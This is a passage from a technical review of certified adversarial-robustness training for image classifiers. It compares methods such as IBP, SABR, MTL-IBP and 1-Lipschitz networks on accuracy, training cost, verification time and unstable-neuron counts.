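The training conditions also varied. On CIFAR-10, the team trained COAP for 60 epochs (passes through the training set), adversarial training for 150, Fast-IBP for 160, and IBP and CROWN-IBP for 2,000. For each certified method, they used the settings its developers had proposed, including batch normalisation for Fast-IBP. De Palma and colleagues criticise the inconsistent schedules and optimisers, which make it hard to attribute a difference of a few points to the training loss.

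### Three factors and a proposed explanation

De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared COAP with adversarial training while varying one factor at a time, to find out what widens the deficit. They used CIFAR-10 and an artificial task in which the network must tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. This task had 500 training points in ten dimensions, and its network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons.

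One factor was the shape of the perturbation region. The attacker could move an input along only one of k random perpendicular directions at a time. With more directions, the attacker is more likely to have one that points towards the nearest input of another class, even though the radius stays the same. As k grew, COAP's deficit reached 25 points in clean accuracy and 45 points in adversarial accuracy on the spheres, and 15 and 5 points respectively on CIFAR-10. These adversarial accuracies are exact because a program can search each line completely.

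For ℓ2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, COAP's deficit under attack also grew with the radius, from 1.6 points at 9/255 to 7.0 at 18/255, 14.9 at 36/255 and 24.4 at 72/255.

The last was the margin between classes, or the smallest distance between two data points with different labels. The team could not change the margin for photographs, so they moved the two spheres closer together. The deficit rose to about 30 points in clean accuracy and 35 in adversarial accuracy.

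Their proposed explanation is that all three changes make more neurons unstable during training. Relaxations are loosest for unstable neurons, so the training loss covers outputs that no permitted input can produce. Some of these outputs lie across the boundary between classes, and training the network to guard against them lowers its accuracy. The number of unstable neurons did rise with each change, but this is a correlation, and they acknowledge that no experiment can change the number of unstable neurons while holding everything else fixed.

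The finding about the radius doesn't hold for all relaxations. On MNIST under ℓ∞ perturbations, Fast-IBP's lead over adversarial training grows with the radius, from 0.4 points at 0.1 to 21.7 points at 0.4, while COAP falls 48.5 points behind. On CIFAR-10, the best relaxation goes from 7.9 points behind at 4/255 to 2.5 points ahead at 8/255. Fast-IBP has the loosest bounds but benefits most from a larger radius, so the looser bounds at larger radii can't fully explain the radius's effect.

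### How far the results apply to SABR and MTL-IBP

Unlike the four relaxation methods, SABR and MTL-IBP can be tuned to approach adversarial training, so a large deficit isn't built into them.

CTBench reports that on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP trails PGD training by 16.31 points in adversarial accuracy, SABR by 6.85 and MTL-IBP by 4.72. The 2023 result therefore holds at small radii in direction but not in size. The exceptions at large ℓ∞ radii also hold, at least against a plain PGD baseline. Gowal and colleagues found in 2018 that IBP could beat adversarial training under attack on MNIST at 0.3 and 0.4, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

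The unstable-neuron explanation is plausible for SABR and MTL-IBP, since both still use interval bounds. But the 2023 experiments on the three factors used only COAP, so they are weak evidence about either method.

### Tuning certified losses for accuracy under attack

CTBench chose each configuration for its certified accuracy, so its adversarial accuracies are by-products. De Palma and colleagues instead tuned certified training losses for adversarial accuracy. They worked mainly with MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, which multiplies the two losses instead of adding them:

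L = L_adv^(1−α) · L_IBP^α.

The first experiments used an 18-layer network and a short training schedule of 30 epochs, a common setting in research on fast adversarial training. When Exp-IBP was tuned for certification on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, interval bounds certified almost 20% of the validation images, but accuracy under attack fell well below that of adversarial training alone. MTL-IBP could not reach a meaningful certified accuracy on this network.

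Tuning for accuracy under attack gave a different result. Added to FGSM training, both losses prevented catastrophic overfitting at 8/255 and at 24/255, a change of almost a tenth of the pixel range. So did ForwAbs, a simpler penalty that the team introduced. It starts with the width of the input intervals and multiplies it by the absolute values of each layer's weights in turn, ignoring the ReLUs:

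δ¹ = 2ε|W¹|1, δᵏ = |Wᵏ|δᵏ⁻¹.

Here 1 is a vector of ones. The training loss is L_adv plus λ times the sum of the final widths. ForwAbs does not bound the worst-case loss, so its success suggests that keeping the intervals narrow is enough to prevent the failure.

The team then replaced FGSM with N-FGSM, a stronger single-step attack that starts from a noisy image but still suffers from catastrophic overfitting at large radii. Adding Exp-IBP to N-FGSM training gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack than five-step PGD training at a radius of 24/255. On CIFAR-10, with shallower networks and longer training schedules, IBP training alone beat ten-step PGD training at large radii.

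These gains are limited to certain settings, as the paper makes clear, and they don't overturn CTBench's result at 2/255. But they show that the adversarial accuracies in CTBench understate what the losses can achieve. De Palma and colleagues tuned their networks for adversarial accuracy, and these did better under attack than networks from earlier certified training papers.

### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

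CC-Dist and AD-CERT, the two 2026 methods in which one network (the student) imitates an adversarially trained one (the teacher), try to keep some of the strengths of adversarial training while making the network easier to certify. CC-Dist adds its imitation term to the CC-IBP loss. AD-CERT's loss is:

L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x_adv) + α · L_IBP,

where KL measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The student must therefore give the same answer on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original.

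The attack in this loss is essential for robustness. Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term and trained a student to match the teacher on clean images only. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student reached 81.32% clean accuracy but only 0.52% accuracy under AutoAttack. With attacked images in the loss, clean accuracy was 77.08% and AutoAttack accuracy was 41.64%.

De Palma seeks a better trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, while Melis and colleagues treat certified accuracy as the primary metric. Both papers measure adversarial accuracy with AutoAttack. In the table, the figures for CC-IBP and CC-Dist are averages over six runs.

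| Setting | Method | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83 | 69.03 | 63.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13 | 36.06 | 34.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
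| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31 | 30.00 | 26.45 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86 | 32.30 | 27.61 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

CC-Dist improves on CC-IBP in all three accuracies, although at 8/255 only the gain in clean accuracy is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Its adversarial accuracy is also close to its teachers' at small radii. In the run that De Palma compared directly, the student's adversarial accuracy was 2.55 points below its teacher's on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 1.87 points below on TinyImageNet, while its clean accuracy was 6.68 and 3.40 points below. At 8/255, the student was 4.82 points behind in adversarial accuracy and 23 points behind in clean accuracy.

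AD-CERT shows a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. On the MNIST test set at 0.3, however, the student is certainly more robust than its teacher, because its certified accuracy (93.98%) is higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack (93.83%).

Melis and colleagues ran both AD-CERT and CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy, but CC-Dist had higher accuracy under attack (69.97% against 68.38%). On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist also led under attack, by 1.98 points, and trailed in certified accuracy, by 4.11 points. At 8/255, AD-CERT was ahead on both measures.

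On these results, either network could be more robust at 2/255, since AD-CERT's true robust accuracy lies between 65.20% and 68.38% and CC-Dist's between 59.80% and 69.97%. AD-CERT is the better choice for a user who needs a proof for each image. If resistance to AutoAttack is enough, CC-Dist is preferable, and the adversarially trained teacher does better still on both clean and attacked images.

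## Training cost and certification time

Accuracy tables leave out the computing time spent on training a certified network and certifying its predictions. That time goes to four tasks: training the network once, repeating the training dozens or hundreds of times to search for hyperparameters, certifying a test set to get the published certified accuracy, and certifying new inputs after deployment. The time spent on the last task grows with every input that needs a proof.

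### One training run

Mao and colleagues express the training time for one batch as a multiple of T, the time standard training takes on the same batch. IBP takes 2T because it passes a lower and an upper bound through the network. CROWN-IBP with loss fusion takes 4T because it also calculates linear bounds backward through the network. Without loss fusion, the time for that backward calculation would grow with the number of classes. SABR runs an attack and then an IBP pass, so it takes (M + 2)T, where M is the total number of attack steps across all random restarts. CTBench gives the same formula for MTL-IBP.

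TAPS is more complicated because its cost depends on the number of classes, K, and on where the network is split. If t is the standard training time for the first part, the cost is

2t + K · (M + 1) · (T − t).

The 2t term accounts for computing interval bounds on the first part. TAPS then runs a separate attack on the second part for each class, to estimate how high that class's score can go relative to the correct class's score. Each of these K attacks has M steps plus one loss computation, and each step or loss computation takes T − t because it runs only through the second part. STAPS adds (M + 1)T for the attack that places its small box.

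With 10 classes and 24 attack steps, the TAPS formula becomes 2t + 250(T − t). If the second part accounts for half the training time, the total is 126T, which is 63 times that of IBP. If it accounts for only 1%, the total is about 4.5T.

CTBench also lists measured training times, which can be used to check the formulas. The attacks used three restarts, with 8 steps each at CIFAR-10 2/255 (M = 24) and 10 steps each at 8/255 (M = 30), except that MTL-IBP used one step per restart at 8/255 (M = 3). The table gives each method's training time as a multiple of IBP's.

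| Method | Cost per batch | Formula, 2/255 | Measured, 2/255 | Formula, 8/255 | Measured, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CROWN-IBP | 4T | 2 | 2.3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| SABR | (M + 2)T | 13 | 2.0 | 16 | 3.7 |
| MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | 13 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| PGD training | (M + 1)T | 12.5 | 2.3 | 15.5 | 5.8 |

The formulas work well for CROWN-IBP and for MTL-IBP with few attack steps. With many steps, they greatly overstate the training time. They also predict that SABR takes slightly longer than PGD training, but SABR was faster at both radii.

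Part of the error probably comes from counting each attack step as a full T. An attack step needs gradients for the image but not for the network's weights, which might save a third of the work. That would lower SABR's predicted multiple at 2/255 from 13 to 9, still far above the measured 2. Running the three restarts in parallel and work that all methods share, such as loading images, could each account for some of the rest.

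At 2/255, where the second part of TAPS contains five of the network's six ReLU layers, TAPS took about nine times as long as IBP. The formula would predict a factor of at least 63 if that part took at least half the training time. But the formula does explain why the position of the split matters so much. At 2/255, TAPS took 110,000 seconds, while STAPS, with only one ReLU layer in its second part, took 45,000. At 8/255, both had one ReLU layer in the second part, and STAPS was three times slower than TAPS.

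One run at 2/255 took about 3.3 hours for IBP, 6.7 for SABR, 7.5 for CROWN-IBP, 10 for MTL-IBP, 12.5 for STAPS and 31 for TAPS. Longer training did not reliably give higher certified accuracy, since TAPS was the slowest certified method in this setting and ranked fourth of six. Mao and colleagues found that extra attack steps lowered MTL-IBP's certified accuracy in most settings, so they used a single step in those settings, which also made training faster.

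### Search and test-set verification

A hyperparameter search multiplies training time by the number of combinations tried. At ten hours per run, all 252 combinations in CTBench's grid for MTL-IBP at 2/255 would have taken about 2,500 hours.

Kaulen and colleagues report how many hours each search behind their Pareto fronts took and the average time that α,β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier they used, spent per test image. Each experiment used one Nvidia H100 GPU, and the timeout was 1,000 seconds.

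| Method | Search, CIFAR-10 2/255 (h) | Search, CIFAR-10 8/255 (h) | Search, TinyImageNet (h) | Per image, CIFAR-10 2/255 (s) | Per image, CIFAR-10 8/255 (s) | Per image, TinyImageNet (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 96 | 159 | 758 | 7.39 | 13.69 | 16.32 |
| CROWN-IBP | 318 | 457 | 1,568 | 27.11 | 9.10 | 15.12 |
| SABR | 227 | 297 | 1,495 | 52.03 | 15.54 | 45.68 |
| MTL-IBP | 237 | 340 | 1,577 | 47.35 | 11.73 | 37.43 |

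A few seconds per image add up over 10,000 images. At CIFAR-10 2/255, the average for IBP comes to

7.39 × 10,000 / 3,600 ≈ 21 hours

per network. The same calculation gives 75 hours for CROWN-IBP, 132 for MTL-IBP and 145 for SABR. Verifying one MTL-IBP network therefore takes more than half as long as the whole search, and the team verified ten of them.

For all four methods together, the searches at 2/255 took 877 hours and verification took 3,883. On TinyImageNet, where training is slower and the team verified fewer networks, the searches took 5,397 hours and verification took 1,714. The three settings took about 14,700 hours in total, or 20 months on a single GPU.

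CROWN-IBP had the longest search on CIFAR-10, about three times as long as IBP's, although it needs only twice as much computation as IBP according to CTBench's formula. Kaulen and colleagues had turned off loss fusion on CIFAR-10, so each batch needed bounds for every class. Reports of the accuracy gained by turning off loss fusion should also include the added search time.

The ranking of methods by verification time also depends on the radius. IBP networks were by far the fastest to verify at 2/255, but at 8/255 they took slightly longer on average than MTL-IBP networks. The IBP front at 8/255 includes networks trained mostly for clean accuracy, which are probably harder to verify.

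A larger network takes more computation to train, but it need not take longer to verify. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the MTL-IBP search at 2/255 with narrow and wide versions of the seven-layer network, using a 300-second timeout. The search took 182 hours for the narrow version and 409 for the wide one. Verification averaged 16.6 seconds per image for the narrow networks and 14.0 for the wide ones.

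### What a timeout does to the average

With a timeout of 1,000 seconds, an image that would need a week of verification adds only 1,000 seconds to the total. If tᵢ is the time that image i would need and τ is the timeout, the reported average over N images is

(1/N) · Σ min(tᵢ, τ).

The average verification time is a lower bound on the average time needed to decide every image, and a small share of hard images can dominate it. If 4% of images reach a 1,000-second time limit, they alone add 40 seconds to the average.

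Kaulen and colleagues' results with a shorter timeout show that a small share of images took most of the verification time. With a timeout of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying the ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours, or 47.2 seconds per image. With a timeout of 100 seconds, it took 208 hours, or 7.5 seconds per image. The difference of 39.7 seconds, which is 84% of the longer run's time, was spent on images that ran past 100 seconds. Each of these images can add at most 900 seconds, so they made up at least 4.4% of all images. Each also took 100 seconds in the shorter run, so they made up at most 7.5%.

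A low average verification time can also come from a network that isn't robust. If an attack quickly finds adversarial examples for almost every image, the verifier finishes early and certifies almost nothing. Verification time is therefore informative only alongside certified accuracy.

### Why the hardware matters

CTBench's training times show how much the GPU affects speed. On CIFAR-10, IBP training took about 75 seconds per epoch at radius 2/255 on an Nvidia L4 and about 46 seconds at 8/255 on an RTX 2080 Ti, with the same architecture and batch size. The difference therefore mostly reflects the GPUs, not the radii.

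Hardware can affect certified accuracy as well as verification time. A faster GPU does more computation within a fixed timeout, so the verifier may finish more proofs. A GPU with more memory can also process more subproblems at once. Kaulen and colleagues set the number of subproblems per batch as high as their hardware allowed. A certified accuracy measured with a timeout of 1,000 seconds is therefore incomplete unless the GPU is also named.

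Verification times from different papers are even harder to compare. CTBench lists 270,000 seconds for certifying its MTL-IBP network at 2/255, or 27 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues averaged 47 seconds per image, despite using a much faster GPU. The two teams used different verifiers and networks, and either difference could explain the gap.

CTBench's certification times are also not quite consistent with its accuracies. The MTL-IBP network at 2/255 left 328 images undecided. If the verifier had spent the full 1,000 seconds on each in turn, those images alone would have taken 328,000 seconds, more than the listed total. On TinyImageNet, 76 undecided images would have taken 76,000 seconds, but the listed total is 5,100. The verifier may have given up early on some images or worked on several at once. Either way, these times are only a rough guide to how much computation a certificate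 requires.

### Rankings under different verification budgets

Which network has the highest certified accuracy can depend on the time available for verification. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 2/255, switching from interval bounds to slower, complete verification raises the certified accuracy of CTBench's MTL-IBP network from 0.62% to 64.41%. The same switch raises the certified accuracy of CTBench's IBP network only from 54.22% to 55.99%.

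Under interval bounds, the six methods rank, from best to worst, IBP, CROWN-IBP, TAPS, SABR, STAPS, MTL-IBP. Complete verification exactly reverses this order. CROWN-IBP bounds give the same order as interval bounds, except that CROWN-IBP moves ahead of IBP by 0.29 points.

The IBP and MTL-IBP networks differ just as much in the work needed to certify them. Interval bounds alone provide 97% of the IBP network's certificates. After CROWN-IBP bounds were applied, branch and bound had to supply 142 more proofs for the IBP network and 4,110 for the MTL-IBP network.

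Mao and colleagues tuned every network for its accuracy under complete verification, which favours a small α for MTL-IBP at this radius. If MTL-IBP were tuned for interval bounds instead, it should do at least as well as IBP, apart from variation between runs, because it is the same as IBP when α = 1. Their results therefore do not show that MTL-IBP is a bad method when compute for verification is limited.

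Kaulen and colleagues' search is closer to a fair test because it selected networks using fast verifiers, the strongest of which was CROWN. At 2/255, MTL-IBP and SABR have larger hypervolumes than IBP and CROWN-IBP (0.457). These figures appear to rest on the fast verifiers. If so, the newer methods keep their lead under verification that takes fairly little compute when researchers tune them for it. At 8/255, IBP has the largest hypervolume (0.213), followed by CROWN-IBP (0.207), MTL-IBP (0.203) and SABR (0.194).

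CROWN is still much slower than interval bounds, however, and a search scored by intervals alone might give another order at 2/255.

### How long a timeout an evaluation needs

Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the timeout from 1,000 to 100 seconds largely preserved their CIFAR-10 fronts. In their two examples, both at 2/255, verification time fell by a factor of 6.3 for MTL-IBP and 7.0 for SABR (from 1,585 to 227 hours), although they describe the saving as more than tenfold. On TinyImageNet they needed a timeout of 250 seconds per image, which reduced the time by a factor of only 1.7 for MTL-IBP and 2.0 for SABR.

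Shorter timeouts lower the certified accuracies, but by similar amounts in most cases, so the same configurations stay on the front. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend a short timeout for finding good configurations and a long one for the final results in a paper. They also advise researchers who need to save computing time to shorten the timeout before reducing the number of trials, because running fewer trials degraded the fronts more.

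A new method scored at 100 seconds would still be at a disadvantage against published figures at 1,000.

### Whether networks should be cheap to verify

Kaulen and colleagues argue that certified training should aim for networks that need little computation to verify. They think the field has instead used ever longer timeouts to gain a few more proofs, and they cite the papers on SABR and MTL-IBP as examples. Fair evaluation already needs so much computing power that it may exclude groups without large clusters. They add that the results with a 100-second timeout show that long timeouts aren't needed to tell methods apart.

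That last point is a better argument for shorter timeouts than for a change of goal. A verifier with a timeout of 100 seconds per image still runs branch and bound and averages 7.5 seconds on the MTL-IBP networks. Aiming for verification that takes very little compute, for example with interval bounds, would require training quite different networks and would probably lower accuracy somewhat. At 2/255, the IBP network that does so well under interval bounds has a clean accuracy of 67.49%, over 11 points below MTL-IBP's.

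A test set needs to be certified only once per network, and the 132 hours for an MTL-IBP network are short compared with the years it might be in use. Each image is a separate problem, so the work can run in parallel, and 100 GPUs could finish it in under two hours. A team that needs only an estimate can verify a random sample. A thousand images would take about 13 hours and give the certified accuracy to within roughly three percentage points.

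This reply works if the user wants to know how robust the network is on average, but not if a team must score hundreds of networks during a search or the user wants a proof for each new input. At 47 seconds per image, a million inputs would take one H100 about 18 months, and a system that has to react within a second could not wait for most of the difficult proofs.

Verification may take even longer in deployment than the test-set average suggests. On a test set, a verifier can skip every image that the network misclassifies, because such an image cannot count as certified. In deployment, nobody knows the correct class, so the verifier can only try to prove that the network's answer stays the same throughout the box, and it has to do this for wrong answers too.

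A user can shorten certification by running interval bounds first, then linear bounds, and branch and bound only if time remains. Interval bounds certify nearly all the provable images for CTBench's IBP network, but about 64% of the certificates for its MTL-IBP network require branch and bound. Some training methods are also designed to reduce the number of unstable neurons, which leaves fewer cases for branch and bound to split.

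### Networks that certify in a single pass

Another family of networks needs no verifier. These networks are built only from 1-Lipschitz layers, which never increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network is also 1-Lipschitz. Distance here means the ℓ2 norm, the overall length of a change, so these networks certify a different kind of robustness from the methods above.

The certificate follows from the scores. If an input moves by a distance d, the score vector moves by at most d, and the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 · d. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

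d < (highest score − second-highest score) / √2.

For example, a lead of 0.3 certifies the network up to a distance of about 0.21. Running the network once gives both the answer and the certificate, whereas randomized smoothing, which certifies by adding random noise, can need up to 100,000 runs for one input.

The difficulty is in training, because convolutional layers do not stay 1-Lipschitz by themselves. Researchers have proposed many constructions that enforce the property, and these need very different amounts of computing resources. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which proposed a layer called CPL, compared it with two rivals on different architectures because the layers were too dissimilar to share one. Published results also come from networks of very different sizes. A leading result for CPL comes from a network with 236 million parameters,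 and one for a rival called SOC comes from a network with 21 million.

Prach, Brau and colleagues tested seven layer types on the same architecture in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024). They scored each type from 1 to 5 on clean accuracy, certified accuracy, training time, inference time, training memory and inference memory. A chart for each type shows all six scores, so readers can apply their own weights.

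They also fixed the training time instead of the number of epochs. Each network trained for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, so networks with faster layers could make more passes through the data. CTBench and Kaulen et al. instead gave every method the same or nearly the same number of epochs, regardless of how long training took.

The tests covered four datasets and four network sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, the team usually tried 16 random pairs of learning rate and weight decay in two-hour runs. To avoid tuning on the test set, they chose the pair with the highest certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on a held-out tenth of the training data. The longer runs reused the settings from the two-hour search, which may have disadvantaged slow layers.

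The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) lists how many epochs fit into two hours. On CIFAR-10, the figures for four of the layers are:

| Layer | 1.5M parameters | 6M parameters | 25M parameters | 100M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 836 | 797 | 522 | 194 |
| SOC | 371 | 336 | 201 | 77 |
| Cayley | 356 | 214 | 70 | 17 |
| LOT | 222 | 68 | 11 | – |

Cayley and LOT slow down so sharply because they transform the layer's weights at every training step, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of channels and with the image size. In use, the program can store the transformed weights instead of recomputing them. SOC, by contrast, needs a lot of computation in use because it approximates each layer by applying a series of convolutions to every new input. The series has 5 terms in training and 12 in use.

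In the appendix's ranking by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, the 25-million-parameter and 100-million-parameter SOC networks take the top two places, and the CPL networks of the same sizes take the next two. The 6-million LOT network ranks fifth of 27, but the 25-million one ranks second to last, probably because it could complete so few epochs. A comparison at equal epochs would have hidden this drop. CPL looks better for users who care about speed, since it completes about two and a half times as many epochs as SOC at the larger sizes and needs only two convolutions per layer at inference.

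Sixteen two-hour runs for each of the 27 CIFAR-10 networks take 864 hours in total. Kaulen and colleagues spent a similar 877 hours on their searches at 2/255, though the comparison is approximate because the GPUs differ. They then needed 3,883 hours to certify their networks, whereas certifying a 1-Lipschitz network takes one ordinary pass over the test set.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 certified accuracies are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, changing every input value by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 111/255, three times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255. But that radius allows a single value to change by 36/255, far more than the ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. Neither certificate implies the other, so a user has to decide which changes matter before comparing training and certification times.

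More recent 1-Lipschitz networks can be much larger. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) cites a 2026 paper on LipNeXt that, according to its title, scales to billion-parameter models. A billion parameters is about ten times the largest size that Prach and colleagues tested, and a budget of 24 hours on one A100 would probably allow very few epochs for a network that large.

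## Unstable neurons and other measurements inside the network

Branch and bound is slow mainly because of unstable neurons, the ReLU neurons that can switch on or off as the input changes within the perturbation radius. Researchers have counted these neurons and trained networks to have fewer of them. They have also measured how loose a network's interval bounds are and how many of its neurons are in use. These measurements help explain differences in certified accuracy, but a method that produces fewer unstable neurons is not necessarily better. Among the certified methods in CTBench, networks with more unstable neurons tend to have higher certified accuracy.

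### A penalty on unstable neurons

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases a verifier has to consider. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) expect a network with 1,000 neurons, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 neurons, all unstable.

They added a penalty on unstable neurons to adversarial training. If l and u are the lower and upper interval bounds on a neuron's input, their product is negative when the neuron counts as unstable. The penalty for each neuron is

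−tanh(1 + u · l).

The function is close to 1 when the product of the two bounds is strongly negative and close to −1 when it is strongly positive. Because the function changes smoothly, gradient descent can use it to gradually move both bounds to the same side of zero. It could not use a plain count of unstable neurons, which changes only in whole-number jumps and has zero gradient between them.

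The team tested the penalty with an exact verifier and a timeout of 120 seconds per image. The table shows results for a small MNIST network at radius 0.1, and each row adds one technique to the row above. The times cover only solving, and the first row is a rough estimate from 100 images with a one-hour timeout.

| Training | Unstable neurons per image | Solving time (s) | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
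|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,517.9 | 2,970.43 | 99.17 | 19.00 |
| + L1 penalty on weights | 505.3 | 21.99 | 99.00 | 82.17 |
| + removal of tiny weights | 502.7 | 11.71 | 98.99 | 89.13 |
| + removal of rarely needed ReLUs | 278.2 | 6.43 | 98.94 | 91.58 |
| + stability penalty | 101.0 | 0.49 | 98.68 | 94.33 |

The stability penalty made solving 13 times faster and lowered clean accuracy by 0.26 points. But the verifier has to set up a problem for each image before solving it. With setup included, the average time fell by a factor of three, from about 16.0 to 5.5 seconds.

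Solving time depends on more than the number of unstable neurons. Removing tiny weights barely changed that number, but it simplified the solver's problem, which nearly halved the solving time and raised certified accuracy by seven points.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced accuracy more. The last column below gives an upper limit on true robust accuracy, from a PGD attack or the verifier's counterexamples, whichever is lower. "Simple bounds" means training used interval bounds for the penalty, which are looser but take less computation.

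| Radius and training | Unstable neurons | Solving time (s) | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Upper limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, no penalty | 360.0 | 21.75 | 64.64 | 45.53 | 50.23 |
| 2/255, penalty | 234.3 | 13.50 | 61.12 | 45.93 | 47.79 |
| 2/255, penalty, simple bounds | 170.1 | 6.30 | 57.83 | 44.44 | 45.33 |
| 8/255, no penalty | 665.9 | 82.91 | 50.69 | 7.09 | 31.28 |
| 8/255, penalty | 54.2 | 22.33 | 40.45 | 20.27 | 22.74 |
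| 8/255, penalty, simple bounds | 277.8 | 33.63 | 46.19 | 18.90 | 26.07 |

At 8/255, the penalty almost tripled certified accuracy, but it lowered clean accuracy by ten points and the upper limit on robust accuracy from 31.28% to 22.74%. The network without the penalty may therefore be more robust, even though the verifier could prove much less about it in 120 seconds. At 2/255, the network with the fewest unstable neurons was the fastest to verify but had the lowest certified accuracy of the three. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons than their penalty leaves.

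The count also predicts solving time poorly across networks. The network with 54.2 unstable neurons at 8/255 took more than three times as long per image as the one with 170.1 at 2/255.

### Keeping neurons active

A stable neuron is either active throughout the box or inactive throughout it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that IBP training favours inactive neurons. An inactive neuron outputs only zero, so its interval has no width and adds no looseness to later layers, whereas an active neuron passes on its whole interval. Training can therefore tighten the bounds by switching neurons off, but a network with too many inactive neurons has less capacity to classify images.

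They addressed this with two regularisation terms during warm-up, the phase in which the training radius grows from zero to its target. One penalises a layer if its average interval width is more than a set multiple of the width at the input. The other penalises an imbalance between the active and inactive neurons' contributions to each layer's mean and variance. Neither term directly minimises the number of unstable neurons, and both fade out by the end of warm-up.

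The team trained CNN7, the seven-layer network that CTBench also uses, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with five runs per setting. All four settings below use the team's new initialisation and batch normalisation on every layer.

| Regularisation | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 45.41 | 32.37 |
| Interval width only | 46.92 | 33.26 |
| Balance only | 46.71 | 33.54 |
| Both | 48.28 | 34.42 |

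Together, the terms raised certified accuracy by about two points, several times the standard deviation between runs. By contrast, Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Lee and colleagues as showing that Xiao and colleagues' penalty does not improve certified training.

### Two ways of counting unstable neurons

An exact count of unstable neurons would require finding the true range of every neuron's input, which takes too much computation for a large network. Interval bounds include every value a neuron's input can take and some that it cannot, so they give an upper bound on the count. The resulting count includes every unstable neuron and some stable ones.

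Simple interval bounds overestimate the number of unstable neurons more in deeper layers. Xiao and colleagues compared them with the verifier's tighter analysis on the MNIST network trained without the stability penalty. Both methods gave 61.14 unstable neurons per image in the first layer. In the third layer, intervals gave 69.96 and the verifier's analysis gave 31.73.

Sampling gives a lower bound on the number of unstable neurons. For CTBench, Mao and colleagues ran the network on 50 copies of each image, each with random noise added, and counted the neurons that switched between active and inactive. Any neuron that switches is unstable, but a neuron that stays in one state might still switch at a point the samples missed.

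Such misses are likely because random changes tend to cancel. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs, each with a weight of 1. If every input moves by ε in the worst direction, the sum shifts by 100ε. With CTBench's noise, a typical shift is about 7ε, and the largest of 50 draws would usually stay below 20ε.

The table gives both counts for the CTBench networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, as a percentage of all neurons.

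| Method | Sampled count (lower bound) | Interval count (upper bound) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 | 55.99 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 | 61.27 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16 | 1.69 | 57.11 |
| STAPS | 1.32 | 2.64 | 64.21 |
| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 | 63.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 | 64.41 |

Mao and colleagues describe the sampled count as very close to the interval count for certified networks. This fits IBP, but for MTL-IBP the interval count is more than twice the sampled one. The ranges between the two counts overlap for 12 of the 15 pairs of methods, so they show only that IBP has fewer unstable neurons than STAPS, SABR and MTL-IBP. However, both counts rank all six methods in the same order, which makes that order plausible.

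### The count as a way to rank methods

If fewer unstable neurons meant a better method, certified accuracy should fall down the table. It mostly rises. Ranking the six methods by sampled count and by certified accuracy gives the same rank for IBP and MTL-IBP, and ranks that differ by one place for the other four. The Spearman correlation is therefore

1 − 6 · (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / (6 · (6² − 1)) ≈ 0.89.

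The correlation with clean accuracy is slightly higher, at 0.94. Only 12 of the 720 possible orderings of six methods would agree this well with the certified ranking, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, though, because several methods share components and each method's count comes from a single network.

The correlation also depends on the verifier. Verifying with interval bounds reverses CTBench's ranking, so the correlation becomes −0.89. A user with only enough compute for interval bounds should therefore prefer networks with few unstable neurons.

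Networks from standard and adversarial training don't fit the positive correlation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found the most unstable neurons after standard training. Adversarial training greatly reduced the number, and certified training reduced it further in networks tested at their training radius. On MNIST at radius 0.1, for example, IBP had about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, the stronger of the two adversarial baselines. Yet the adversarially trained networks have a certified accuracy of about zero.

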